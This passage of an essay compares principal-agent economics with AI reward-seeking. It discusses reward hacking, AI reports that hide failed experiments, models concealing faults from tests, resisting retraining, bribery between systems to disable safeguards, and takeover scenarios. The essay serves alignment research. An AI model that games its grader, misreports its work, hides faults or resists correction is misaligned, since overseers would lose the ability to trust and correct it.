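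Mallen, in a Redwood Research essay on the risks from such systems, considers this perhaps their biggest drawback. Developers hope to use AI systems for AI safety research, which is hard to check. For example, a system asked whether a new model is likely to deceive its users might write a long, well-organized report that plays down the experiments that failed, and a reviewer with a day to read it might not notice. Mallen calls this "Potemkin work", after the villages that were supposedly all façade.

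Mallen expects sloppy AI work to harm safety research more than research that makes AI systems more capable, since developers can test a new training method by seeing whether the resulting model scores higher. Sloppy systems could then speed up AI development without speeding up the work meant to make it safe. But he points out that if safety will come mainly from slowing down and having people do the research, sloppy AI labour could even help by giving them more time.

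The evidence from workers supports the first step of this argument, because defects rose when the Chinese factories paid for quantity and nobody seemed to be checking quality. It gives less support to the claim that safety research in particular will suffer. Whether it does depends on how well developers can judge such research, and they may get better at this.

Neglect also doesn't necessarily lead to disaster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed goal defined by outcomes will tend to produce a catastrophe. In their example, a coding agent that does nothing leaves an energy grid running as well as people already run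 it. One that acts at random is unlikely to do much harm, because getting a change to the software accepted takes skill. The danger comes from an agent that is very good at pursuing the wrong objective. The paper also shows that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

### Changing what the system works for

An employer can redirect a pay-driven worker by paying for something else. Mallen likewise expects reward-seekers to respond quickly when the reward changes. Such a system keeps the same goal when the grader changes, so it only has to learn what the new grader rewards and work out how to provide it. A small amount of training might be enough, and if the system trusts its developers, they might only have to describe the new reward.

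A proxy-goal agent, such as the customer-service system whose goal is for customers to sound pleased, should be slower to change because its developers would have to retrain it. But this slowness would be an advantage if the goal were good.

The late version of o3 gives some support to the idea that such systems can be redirected quickly, since whether it kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. OpenAI adds that the versions it tested often followed the grader even when users or developers explicitly wanted the opposite.

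However, these models learned about their graders from training documents, and a model may not believe the same claim in a prompt. Suppose a careless report scores 1 under the old grader and 0.2 under the new one, while a careful report scores 0.7 under the old and 1 under the new. A reward-seeker should write the careful report if it thinks there is more than about a 27 per cent chance that the developers are telling the truth about the new grader.

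Developers could lose even that small amount of trust by lying. Mallen thinks systems that learn during use would probably find out if their developers described rewards that didn't exist. He recommends that developers keep at least one section of the prompt in which everything they say about rewards is true.

Developers who redirect a system may also choose a poor new measure. One remedy is to wait longer before measuring, as the US job-training programme did. For example, developers could judge a piece of research by whether it holds up a year later. If the system cares only about immediate reward, Mallen suggests a chain of forecasts. The system's reward in January would depend on a forecast of the final verdict. Developers would score that forecast against February's, and February's against March's, until the verdict arrived. He warns that this could make the system more responsive to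 long-term incentives from other people, and that the damage could be worse if the system learned to game the long-term measure.

Changing a system's habits may require a reward that exaggerates what users want. Developers often penalize a language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, partly to keep its writing fluent. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives a politically slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent of the time. A user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the developers use those values as rewards, the model gives the neutral answer only 23 per cent of the time. If they use 0 and 3 instead, the figure rises to 69 per cent. But exaggerating the reward too much encourages reward hacking, so developers face a trade-off much like the one over the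 size of a bonus.

It is still unclear whether reward-seekers are easier or harder to correct overall, and *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists this among the questions that need research. The strongest reason to expect trouble correcting them is that a model might please its overseers now in order to do something else later. Such a model might change its behaviour as soon as the reward changed but keep its real aim.

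### Paying a system to cooperate

An employer can also make a pay-driven worker less likely to steal by paying him so well that he won't risk his job. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Mallen proposes something similar for AI systems that only want a high score on their current task. Developers can easily give such a system a high score, as long as they don't catch it doing anything dangerous. He compares this to how stable societies deal with hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, so these societies try to let people get food honestly.

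To find the right payment, the developers would give the system real tasks and let it choose between two options. One would be a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a small bonus for doing the task well. The other would be a 99 per cent chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most, and a neutral outcome otherwise. The developers would adjust the guaranteed payment until the system was roughly indifferent between the two, then pay that amount in ordinary use whenever the system appeared to cooperate.

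Suppose a score of 1 is the best outcome for a system and 0 the worst, and it expects to average 0.4 by doing its job honestly. Taking over the scoring process would give it 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, so trying would raise its expected score if its chance of success were above 40 per cent. Now suppose the developers promise it 0.99 for cooperating, and it is 90 per cent sure they will keep the promise. Trying would then raise its expected score only if its chance of success were above about 89 per cent.

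This guaranteed payment is close to a flat wage, so the multitask model suggests when it should work. In that model, a mission-driven worker does more unmeasured work for a flat wage than for a bonus, but a purely pay-driven worker does no work at all for a flat wage. Satisfying a system's wish for reward should therefore improve its safety research if it otherwise wants to help, but could reduce its effort if it doesn't. Mallen recognizes this risk, which is one reason for the small bonus.

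Satisfying some of a system's motives could make it more dangerous if it also has a worse one. Mallen imagines a system whose motives are 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent a desire for power. Once the developers satisfy the easy motives, the desire for power could drive most of the system's behaviour, although the system would still have a strong reason to avoid getting caught.

So far, there is little evidence that developers could find out what to pay an AI system. Mallen tried his procedure on Claude Opus 4.6 after showing it a draft of his essay, and the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with another $5 for completing the task. In the other, it refused both options. Its denials may have been accurate. But if it saw reward-seeking as something its developers would disapprove of, it had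 a reason to deny seeking reward.

Developers could also try to give a system a motive that they know how to satisfy. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes this for cases where flawed rewards are likely to produce some bad motive anyway. The spillway is a harmless form of reward-seeking. It should be the motive behind any cheating in training, and developers could then satisfy it in ordinary use. In the first tests, reported in *early stage empirical work on spillway motivations*, the method failed unless the researchers first prepared the model with a "warm-start". Without this, the model cheated as much in use as it had in training.

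### Who else can pay?

An employer who can buy a worker's cooperation has to worry that a rival might offer more. In his essay on risks, Mallen warns that other people or AI systems could promise a reward-seeker what it wants in return for help against its developers. A single copy of a model with ambitious plans might recruit the other copies this way even if none of them shared its ambitions, and keeping the promise would take few resources.

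Suppose another system offers the reward-seeker in the example a score of 1 for disabling a safeguard, and the reward-seeker estimates a 60 per cent chance of receiving it. The offer then has an expected score of 0.6. That is more than the 0.4 the reward-seeker expects from honest work, but less than the 0.89 it expects from a developer who satisfies it. The rewards that discourage the system from taking control could therefore also protect it against bribery.

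This protection depends on the system wanting something that has a limit. If it wanted reward without limit, an outsider could always promise more. The protection also depends on whom the system trusts. If it were sure the outsider would pay and only half sure that its developers would, it should accept the outsider's offer even though the developers had promised it 0.99.

A mission-driven system would be harder to bribe, just as an official who values public service is harder to bribe than one who took the job for the money. Mallen suggests training reward-seekers to respond only to incentives from their developers. For example, developers could train copies of a system in situations that look identical, have different people design the rewards for each copy, and deploy only the copy trained on the developers' own rewards. These proposals are largely untested, and he describes his analysis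 as speculative. The fact that people take bribes doesn't tell us how an AI system would judge a stranger's promise of future reward.

### What permission to cheat teaches

In the daycare study, a fine seemed to change what parents thought they were doing when they came late. How developers describe cheating also seems to affect what a model learns from it.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned reward hacking in training also became misaligned in other ways. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary safety training then eliminated the misalignment in tests that resembled chat. But up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the models had to carry out tasks as agents. Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is allowed, worked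 better and reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent.

This resembles crowding out because the same act affected later behaviour differently depending on how it was framed. But the mechanism may be different. Crowding out weakens a motive a person already had, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that models have learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, and that permission to cheat breaks the association.

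Permission had opposite effects in the two cases. The daycare fine made lateness more common, whereas telling a model that cheating was acceptable in training made it behave better elsewhere. A developer who relied on the daycare study would have predicted the wrong result.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the technique by training models on examples of bad behaviour. In one experiment, every example was a program that passed the given test without solving the problem. The researchers trained some models on these examples with an added instruction to write code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs. When later given problems without the instruction, these models cheated less and solved more problems correctly than models trained on the same examples with no instruction. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well, so the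 improvement didn't come just from changing the prompt.

The exact wording can matter a great deal. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it agreed with users' correct answers to mathematical problems, which also taught it to agree with wrong ones. Telling the model during training to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct reduced this problem much more than telling it to "respond" as if the answer was correct. For a manager trying to prevent crowding out, the choice between those two words would probably not matter.

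Inoculation may also leave some of the bad behaviour hidden. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions while instructing it to do so. The model later gave no misaligned answers to unrelated questions under a harmless prompt similar to the instruction. When the researchers repeated the original instruction, 11.6 per cent of its answers were misaligned, or 21.6 per cent if it had been trained on another model's wrong answers instead of its own. In a different experiment, some models that had learned to write insecure code under an inoculation prompt gave misaligned answers even when later prompted to be truthful.

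These small experiments trained models to copy examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that Anthropic got better results because its models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering, and because reward hacking is probably less closely associated with malice than insecure code is. Even so, a model that behaves well without the inoculation prompt may still misbehave when given a similar prompt.

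### What happens when developers reject visible faults?

A pay scheme affects who stays in a job as well as how hard they work. Similarly, tests of AI systems affect which systems developers keep. If developers reject every version that shows a fault, they will keep both the versions with no fault and those whose faults the test missed.

Suppose developers train 100 versions of a system. Eighty are sound, 15 have a fault that shows up in tests, and 5 have a fault that doesn't. The developers catch and discard 14 of the 15. Of the 86 versions left, 6 are faulty, so testing was worthwhile because it cut the share with a fault from 20 to 7 per cent. But 5 of the 6 remaining faults don't show up in the tests, compared with 5 of 20 before, so running the same tests again will find at most one more.

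If the developers retrain the 14 rejected versions instead of discarding them, the outcome depends on what the training changes. Suppose it fixes half of them and teaches the other half only to pass the test. All 100 versions are then available, but 13 are faulty, and 12 of those faults are hidden. A developer who counted failed tests would see the number fall from 14 to zero and might think the problem was solved.

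Mallen expects this process to favour systems that care about being deployed or have long-term plans, since they have the most reason to behave well during tests. Asking systems to admit their faults could create the same problem, much as an employer who fires everyone who reports a mistake will soon receive few reports. If developers withdraw every system that admits to seeking reward, they will keep those that seek it but won't admit it, along with those that don't seek it.

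There is evidence that faults can survive in a form that standard tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversation. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent when the researchers asked it to format its answers like code. They also trained a version only on insecure code, then trained it further on 10,000 harmless conversations. This version looked safe on standard questions but still gave misaligned answers about 0.4 per cent of the time when asked to use the code format.

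These models may simply have learned to behave badly in situations that resembled part of their training, without hiding anything. The results show that passing a test doesn't prove a fault has gone, but they don't show that testing favours systems which conceal their faults on purpose. To find out whether it does, researchers could train many copies of a model with a known fault, reject those that show it, and repeat this for several rounds. They could then check whether the surviving copies behaved worse when they had good reason to believe nobody was testing them.

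## Where does the analogy between workers and AI systems fail?

Developers can train many copies of an AI system, reject those that show a fault and test how the rest behave when nobody seems to be watching, which an employer can't do with a worker. Differences like this determine which findings about workers apply to AI. The most fundamental difference is in what a reward does.

### Being paid and being changed

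A courier who accepts $2.50 a parcel already wanted money, and the offer changes what he does by changing what he stands to gain. A training reward instead changes what an AI system is disposed to do, and the system doesn't have to want the reward or even know about it.

In Besley and Ghatak's equation for effort, e = b + m, b is the bonus and m is the effort an agent makes without one. Reinforcement is more like a change in m, because it alters what the agent tends to do when no reward is on offer. A worker with m = 0 and a bonus of 0.5 makes an effort of 0.5, but stops when the bonus ends. A system trained to make the same effort may well keep making it after training ends and the rewards stop.

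People learn from feedback and act on their goals throughout their lives, so a bonus can both tempt a worker today and shape her habits over the years. *Two notions of a goal* points out that an AI system whose training has ended still acts on whatever goals it has, but feedback no longer changes them.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that systems trained by reinforcement probably won't come to care mainly about reward. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward.

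Turner imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. Later, the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. Turner sees no reason why it should then want to press the button, since training has never strengthened thoughts about it. If the robot has come to want rubbish in bins, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would teach the robot to care about the button instead.

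Training does select for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the robot earns reward only when rubbish reaches the bin, a robot that wants reward and one that wants rubbish in bins get the same score. He also points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their main goal. Højmark and colleagues mention a similar case in an AI system that earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

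The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. He expects a system that understands the world well, and does whatever it predicts will earn reward, to score higher than one that tries to do the task. Training should therefore favour the reward-seeking system over time.

Whether training favours a system that aims for high ratings over one that aims for the truth depends on how often the two behave differently. Suppose people rate 1,000 answers, and in 20 cases they prefer a flattering mistake to the truth. The system that aims for high ratings can do well on all 1,000, while the truthful one does well on 980. Over time, training might use that 2 per cent difference to shift the truthful system's motive towards high ratings. But it might not if the truthful system never tries flattery, because training can't reward answers the system never gives.

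Turner wrote mainly about systems that begin training with no idea of reward, and he acknowledged that he had not yet analysed training that starts with a language model. Language models have already learned about rewards and graders when reinforcement learning begins, which may help explain why OpenAI's o3 tended to side with its grader more as training went on.

In one test, Højmark and colleagues asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, while apparently stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Turner defines a reward optimizer by this kind of choice, but a single answer can't show that the model makes it reliably. The model might also have read the stray text as an instruction.

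Turner's argument still implies that we can't conclude a system works for reward just because its developers trained it with reward. We can safely assume, by contrast, that most employees want their wages.

### Agents who can't quit

In the linear contract, pay = a + b × measure, the fixed wage a has to be high enough to keep the worker from going elsewhere (the participation constraint). A system in training can't turn down the job, so this constraint doesn't apply to it. An extra $10 a day might stop some of a company's staff from leaving, but adding 10 to every reward has no effect in many training algorithms, because they compare each reward with the average.

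The findings on who takes a job also depend on people being able to choose where they work, as the installers at Safelite could. AI systems don't move between developers in search of better rewards, so any selection comes from the developers' decisions about which versions to keep.

In the single-task model, the best b for an agent who doesn't mind risk is 1, however noisy the measure is. An AI system that doesn't mind risk needs no compensation for an unreliable grader, although the noise may slow its learning.

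The multitask results don't require an agent to dislike risk, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's building contractor example showed, or to dislike work. Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, while developers could in principle design AI agents with no wish to shirk. But even a tireless system has limited computing time, which is enough to produce neglect in Wang and Huang's model.

When an agent doesn't mind risk, economists would normally solve the incentive problem by selling him the firm. An AI system usually has nothing to buy it with. Developers could instead give it a reward equal to the full value of its work, but *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) points out that developers don't know how to specify such a reward, which was the original problem.

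AI systems may not always lack assets or an attitude to risk. Hadfield and Koh discuss giving AI systems legal personhood, which would require them to have assets that a court could seize. They also cite experiments in which language models made choices about risk much as textbook economic agents would, though other work they cite casts doubt on whether the models' preferences are stable. Developers should therefore measure a system's attitude to risk instead of assuming that it has none.

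A system that could resist retraining would also have something like the power to quit. When a contract becomes out of date, one party often has to pay the other to change it, and the old terms affect the price. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that developers might similarly have to "buy out" a very capable system before it would accept a new reward. They call this part of their analysis speculative.

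### Motives that developers choose

An employer can look for mission-driven staff but can do little to change people's motives. Developers influence an AI system's motives directly, although they can't be sure of the result. If they could control those motives precisely, they would have little need for incentive schemes, because they could build a system that cared about the right things.

Choosing an agent's motives can create new problems when several principals do it at once. A negotiator who is less desperate for a deal often gets better terms, so each side wants to send one. Hadfield and Koh note that a human negotiator with exactly the right preferences is hard to find, but an AI system with them is easier to design, at least in theory. Suppose two companies are dividing a gain of $100 and would normally take $50 each. If one sends a system that refuses anything below $60, it gets $10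 more than usual. If both do, they make no deal and lose the whole $100.

Developers can also copy a system, which gives them better evidence than employers have. Researchers in Rwanda had to assign contracts to teachers twice to separate a bonus's effect on recruitment from its effect on effort. Developers can give different rewards to identical copies of a system. They can also repeat a test on a copy that doesn't remember the previous test.

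Copying AI systems makes one of the findings about knaves and knights much less reassuring. Suppose an employer believes each applicant has a 10 per cent chance of being a knave, and that 20 knaves working together could ruin her. If she hires 100 people whose motives are unrelated, she can expect about ten knaves, and the chance of 20 or more is about 1 in 500. If she deploys 100 copies of an AI system that has a 10 per cent chance of being a knave, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 100 are knaves.

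The average number of knaves is the same in both cases, so an employer who looked only at average output would miss the difference. Real copies don't always act alike, since they see different information and have different tasks. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of the agents never joined the attack. But copies' faults are still much more likely to coincide than those of 100 people. Hadfield and Koh similarly argue that ordinary errors may not cancel out if many firms use copies of the same agent.

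### Promising a model money

Crowding out in people often depends on what an incentive seems to reveal about them, the task or the person offering it. An AI system has no evident reputation among friends to protect, but it can still draw conclusions from an offer. It has also learned from many texts about how people react to money and distrust, and it may imitate those reactions.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) looked for human patterns of motivation in five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They assembled 1,305 small tasks and asked each model to rate its motivation to do them from 0 to 100. The models tended to rate coding tasks high and tedious ones, such as counting to a billion, low. When offered two tasks, they also tended to choose the one they had rated higher.

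The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt promising $1,000 for completing the task successfully. The models reported more motivation and became more likely to choose a task that came with the promise. But only some models put in more effort or did slightly better, according to another language model that judged the results. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference had a more reliable effect, reducing both effort and performance.

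Threatening a loss had a stronger effect than promising a gain in every model tested except Llama. This resembles the usual finding that people dislike losses more than they like equivalent gains. But we can't infer from this result how such a threat would affect a model's behaviour over months, when the model could find ways to game its target, as staff may have done at the car dealerships that paid bonuses in advance.

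A model can't spend money, so it is unclear what a promise of $1,000 means to it. It may be continuing the text as a person promised a large bonus would. Some of the models' answers do seem to imitate people's. For example, the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which people in a separate survey expected of humans but not of AI systems.

The correlations between motivation and performance, which ranged from 0.33 to 0.41, are also limited evidence that motivation affects performance, because a lack of ability could lower both. For example, a model that can't count to a billion might rate that task low and do it badly. When Nahum and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the prompt, the results for performance were mixed.

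None of this tests crowding out, because the researchers never withdrew a promise and then compared the model's behaviour with how it behaved before they made the promise. All five models also date from 2024 or early 2025, so current systems may respond differently.

### The terms nobody writes down

No contract covers everything, yet most employees don't exploit every gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with an example from earlier AI research. A robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is put in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A person whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase.

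The person knows that the contract contains implied terms, which come from law and social norms. If she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it or fire her, other people may criticize her, and she will probably feel guilty. An economist who studies her response to the pay for each box can ignore all this because it is always present.

The implied terms also depend on the situation. Breaking a vase may be acceptable if the boxes contain equipment that doctors need urgently, but it may not be if the vase is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think it would be impossible to write all such norms into an AI system. They propose building systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against those actions, much as people feel shame.

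Language models have since made the first half of this proposal look much easier. A current model can usually explain why a worker should avoid the vase, and when she might not have to. The second half is less certain, because a system can know what people would condemn and still give that no weight, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests.

Outside enforcement is also weaker for AI agents. A court can fine a person or order her to pay for damage she causes, but the institutions that identify people and hold them to their agreements don't yet cover AI agents. Hadfield and Koh suggest that the law could make a registered person or company accountable for each agent. They add that this would be difficult, because the law rarely holds people responsible for harm they couldn't have foreseen or prevented.

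A reward that leaves something out is more dangerous than an employment contract with the same omission. Experiments on bonuses may understate the problem for AI, since the workers in them could still be fired or sued, or feel ashamed.

### Does agency theory make disaster unlikely?

Economists and AI researchers have argued over whether the principal-agent literature gives us reason to worry less about AI. Christiano described a future in which powerful AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profits or fewer complaints to the police, while people become less able to get what they actually want. Some of these systems would seek influence for themselves, and eventually people could lose control altogether.

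The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that nothing he knew of in the large literature on agency supported a result as extreme as an AI apocalypse. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and therefore as clever as possible, yet still find only modest losses for the principal. Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old who needs someone to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and argues that the child is not obviously worse off with a cleverer adviser.

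An example shows why the losses in these models are modest. Working carefully costs a miner $30 in effort and raises his chance of finding gold from one-third to two-thirds. Gold is worth an extra $1,500 to the mine's owner, who can't see how carefully he works and can pay him only if he finds gold. To get him to work carefully, she must offer a bonus of at least $90, because the extra one-third chance of getting it has to cover his $30 of effort.

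With that bonus, the miner expects $60 in pay for $30 of effort. The extra $30 is called an agency rent, and he gets it only because the owner can't see his effort. Careful work is worth $500 to the owner on average, so the rent is small by comparison. A cleverer miner would get no more, because the model already assumes that he calculates perfectly.

Now suppose the miner can also plant gold in the mine for $50 and collect the $90 bonus. He makes $40 that way, compared with $30 from working carefully. The owner may then spend a lot of money digging where there is nothing to find. The model leaves out this risk because it is based on the assumption that she knows everything he can do.

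Of the assumptions in most agency models, this is the one that very capable AI systems are most likely to violate. Economists have also written little about principals who understand less than their agents. Models that allow for mistakes usually limit both sides equally or give the advantage to the principal, such as a company dealing with a customer. Agency models also usually assume that courts can enforce the contract.

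The results are also brittle, since a small change in what the principal can observe may change the best contract completely. Economists could add actions that the principal doesn't know about, but the model's predictions would then depend heavily on which actions they added, and including a disastrous action would lead it to predict a disaster.

Christiano's scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. Suppose the child's adviser takes only a normal salary, but saves it for thirty years and spends it on an army. An economist who measured his rent each year would find nothing alarming, because agency models describe what an agent gets from the principal but not what he later does with it.

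Hanson thinks that people who expect AI to be radically different should have to show why. That is reasonable, because we could otherwise dismiss any theory for not covering every case. But some of the reasons are on his own list of what makes agency problems worse, such as hidden actions and agents who coordinate easily. Copies of the same AI system may coordinate more easily than most people can. Courts, rival advisers and loyal relatives also protect the child with the kingdom, who might do much worse with a clever adviser in a country that had none of these.

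Phelps and Ranson reported in 2023 that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' aims in a simple online shopping task. This shows that AI agents can come into conflict with their principals, but not how much harm more capable systems would do. The economic literature can't settle that either. It gives us reason to doubt that cleverness alone leads to disaster, but very little guidance about agents that can do things nobody has thought of.

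### Where AI fits the models better than people do

Some researchers think the principal-agent model suits AI systems particularly well. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) discusses systems in which one AI agent divides a job among several others. The supervising agent often can't see everything the others have read or how they reached their answers. Reading it all could take more working memory than the supervisor has, and would defeat the purpose of delegating.

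They also argue that economists' usual assumption of a rational agent with a clear objective often fits AI systems better than people, because developers train them to optimize an objective. A program doesn't have to get tired, stop work after reaching a daily earnings target, or perform worse under pressure when the prize is large.

But Turner's argument applies here too. Training a system to score well on an objective doesn't mean that the system pursues that objective, or any single goal. A system with a patchwork of habits could get the same scores and then behave unlike any rational agent in a new situation.

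Rauba and colleagues also connect two kinds of AI deception to hidden action and hidden type. A system that is secretly working against its principal is taking a hidden action. One that behaves well in tests so that its developers will deploy it is concealing its type. They admit that this distinction is less clear for AI systems than for people, because nobody has properly defined what a contract with an AI system is. They suggest treating deployment as the start of the contract.

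If an AI system does behave strategically, some economic ideas may be useful that wouldn't apply to a system of simple habits. Employers can sometimes identify able applicants by asking for a qualification that able people find easier to get. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human approval could work similarly. Suppose a well-meaning system loses 1 point by asking, because people rarely change its plans, and a badly motivated one loses 5, because they usually do. If the developers offer 3 points for asking, only the well-meaning system gains by it. This fails if the badly motivated system can talk people into approving its plans.

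AI systems might also be better than people at making commitments. A person who promises to cooperate may be lying, and nobody can read her mind to check. Hadfield and Koh describe models in which programs read each other's code before they act. A program could then cooperate only with programs that will cooperate in return, even if they never meet again. However, this requires code that makes clear how a program will behave, and a language model's behaviour isn't clear from its billions of parameters.

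### Which findings carry over?

The table lists the main economic findings, what each one assumes about the agent or its surroundings, and whether AI systems meet that assumption.

| Finding about people | What it assumes | Does an AI system meet the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy measures call for weaker incentives | The agent dislikes risk | Not necessarily; developers would have to measure this |
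| The fixed wage must be high enough to keep the worker | The agent can refuse or leave | Usually not, unless it can resist retraining |
| Paying for one part of a job leads to neglect of the rest | The agent wants the pay and has limited time or effort | Yes, if it seeks reward |
| People game the measures they are paid on | The agent wants a high score and sees how to get one | Often |
| People mistake the measure for the goal | The measure is easier to think about than the goal | Partly; training can also produce a proxy goal directly |
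| Incentives can crowd out other motives | The agent cares what an incentive implies about the task, the principal or itself | Unclear |
| Pay-driven workers adapt quickly when the pay changes | The agent already wants the pay and believes the offer | Only if it seeks reward and trusts its developers |
| Pay schemes change who takes the job | Agents choose between employers | No; developers choose which systems to keep |
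| Checks can offend committed workers | The agent resents distrust | Unclear; it may imitate people who do |
| A few knaves do limited harm among many knights | Agents' motives are largely independent | No, if the agents are copies of one system |
| Workers rarely exploit every gap in a contract | The agent knows the law and social norms and gives them weight | It knows many of them, but may not give them weight |
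| Agency rents are usually modest | The principal knows what the agent can do, and courts enforce contracts | Doubtful for very capable systems |
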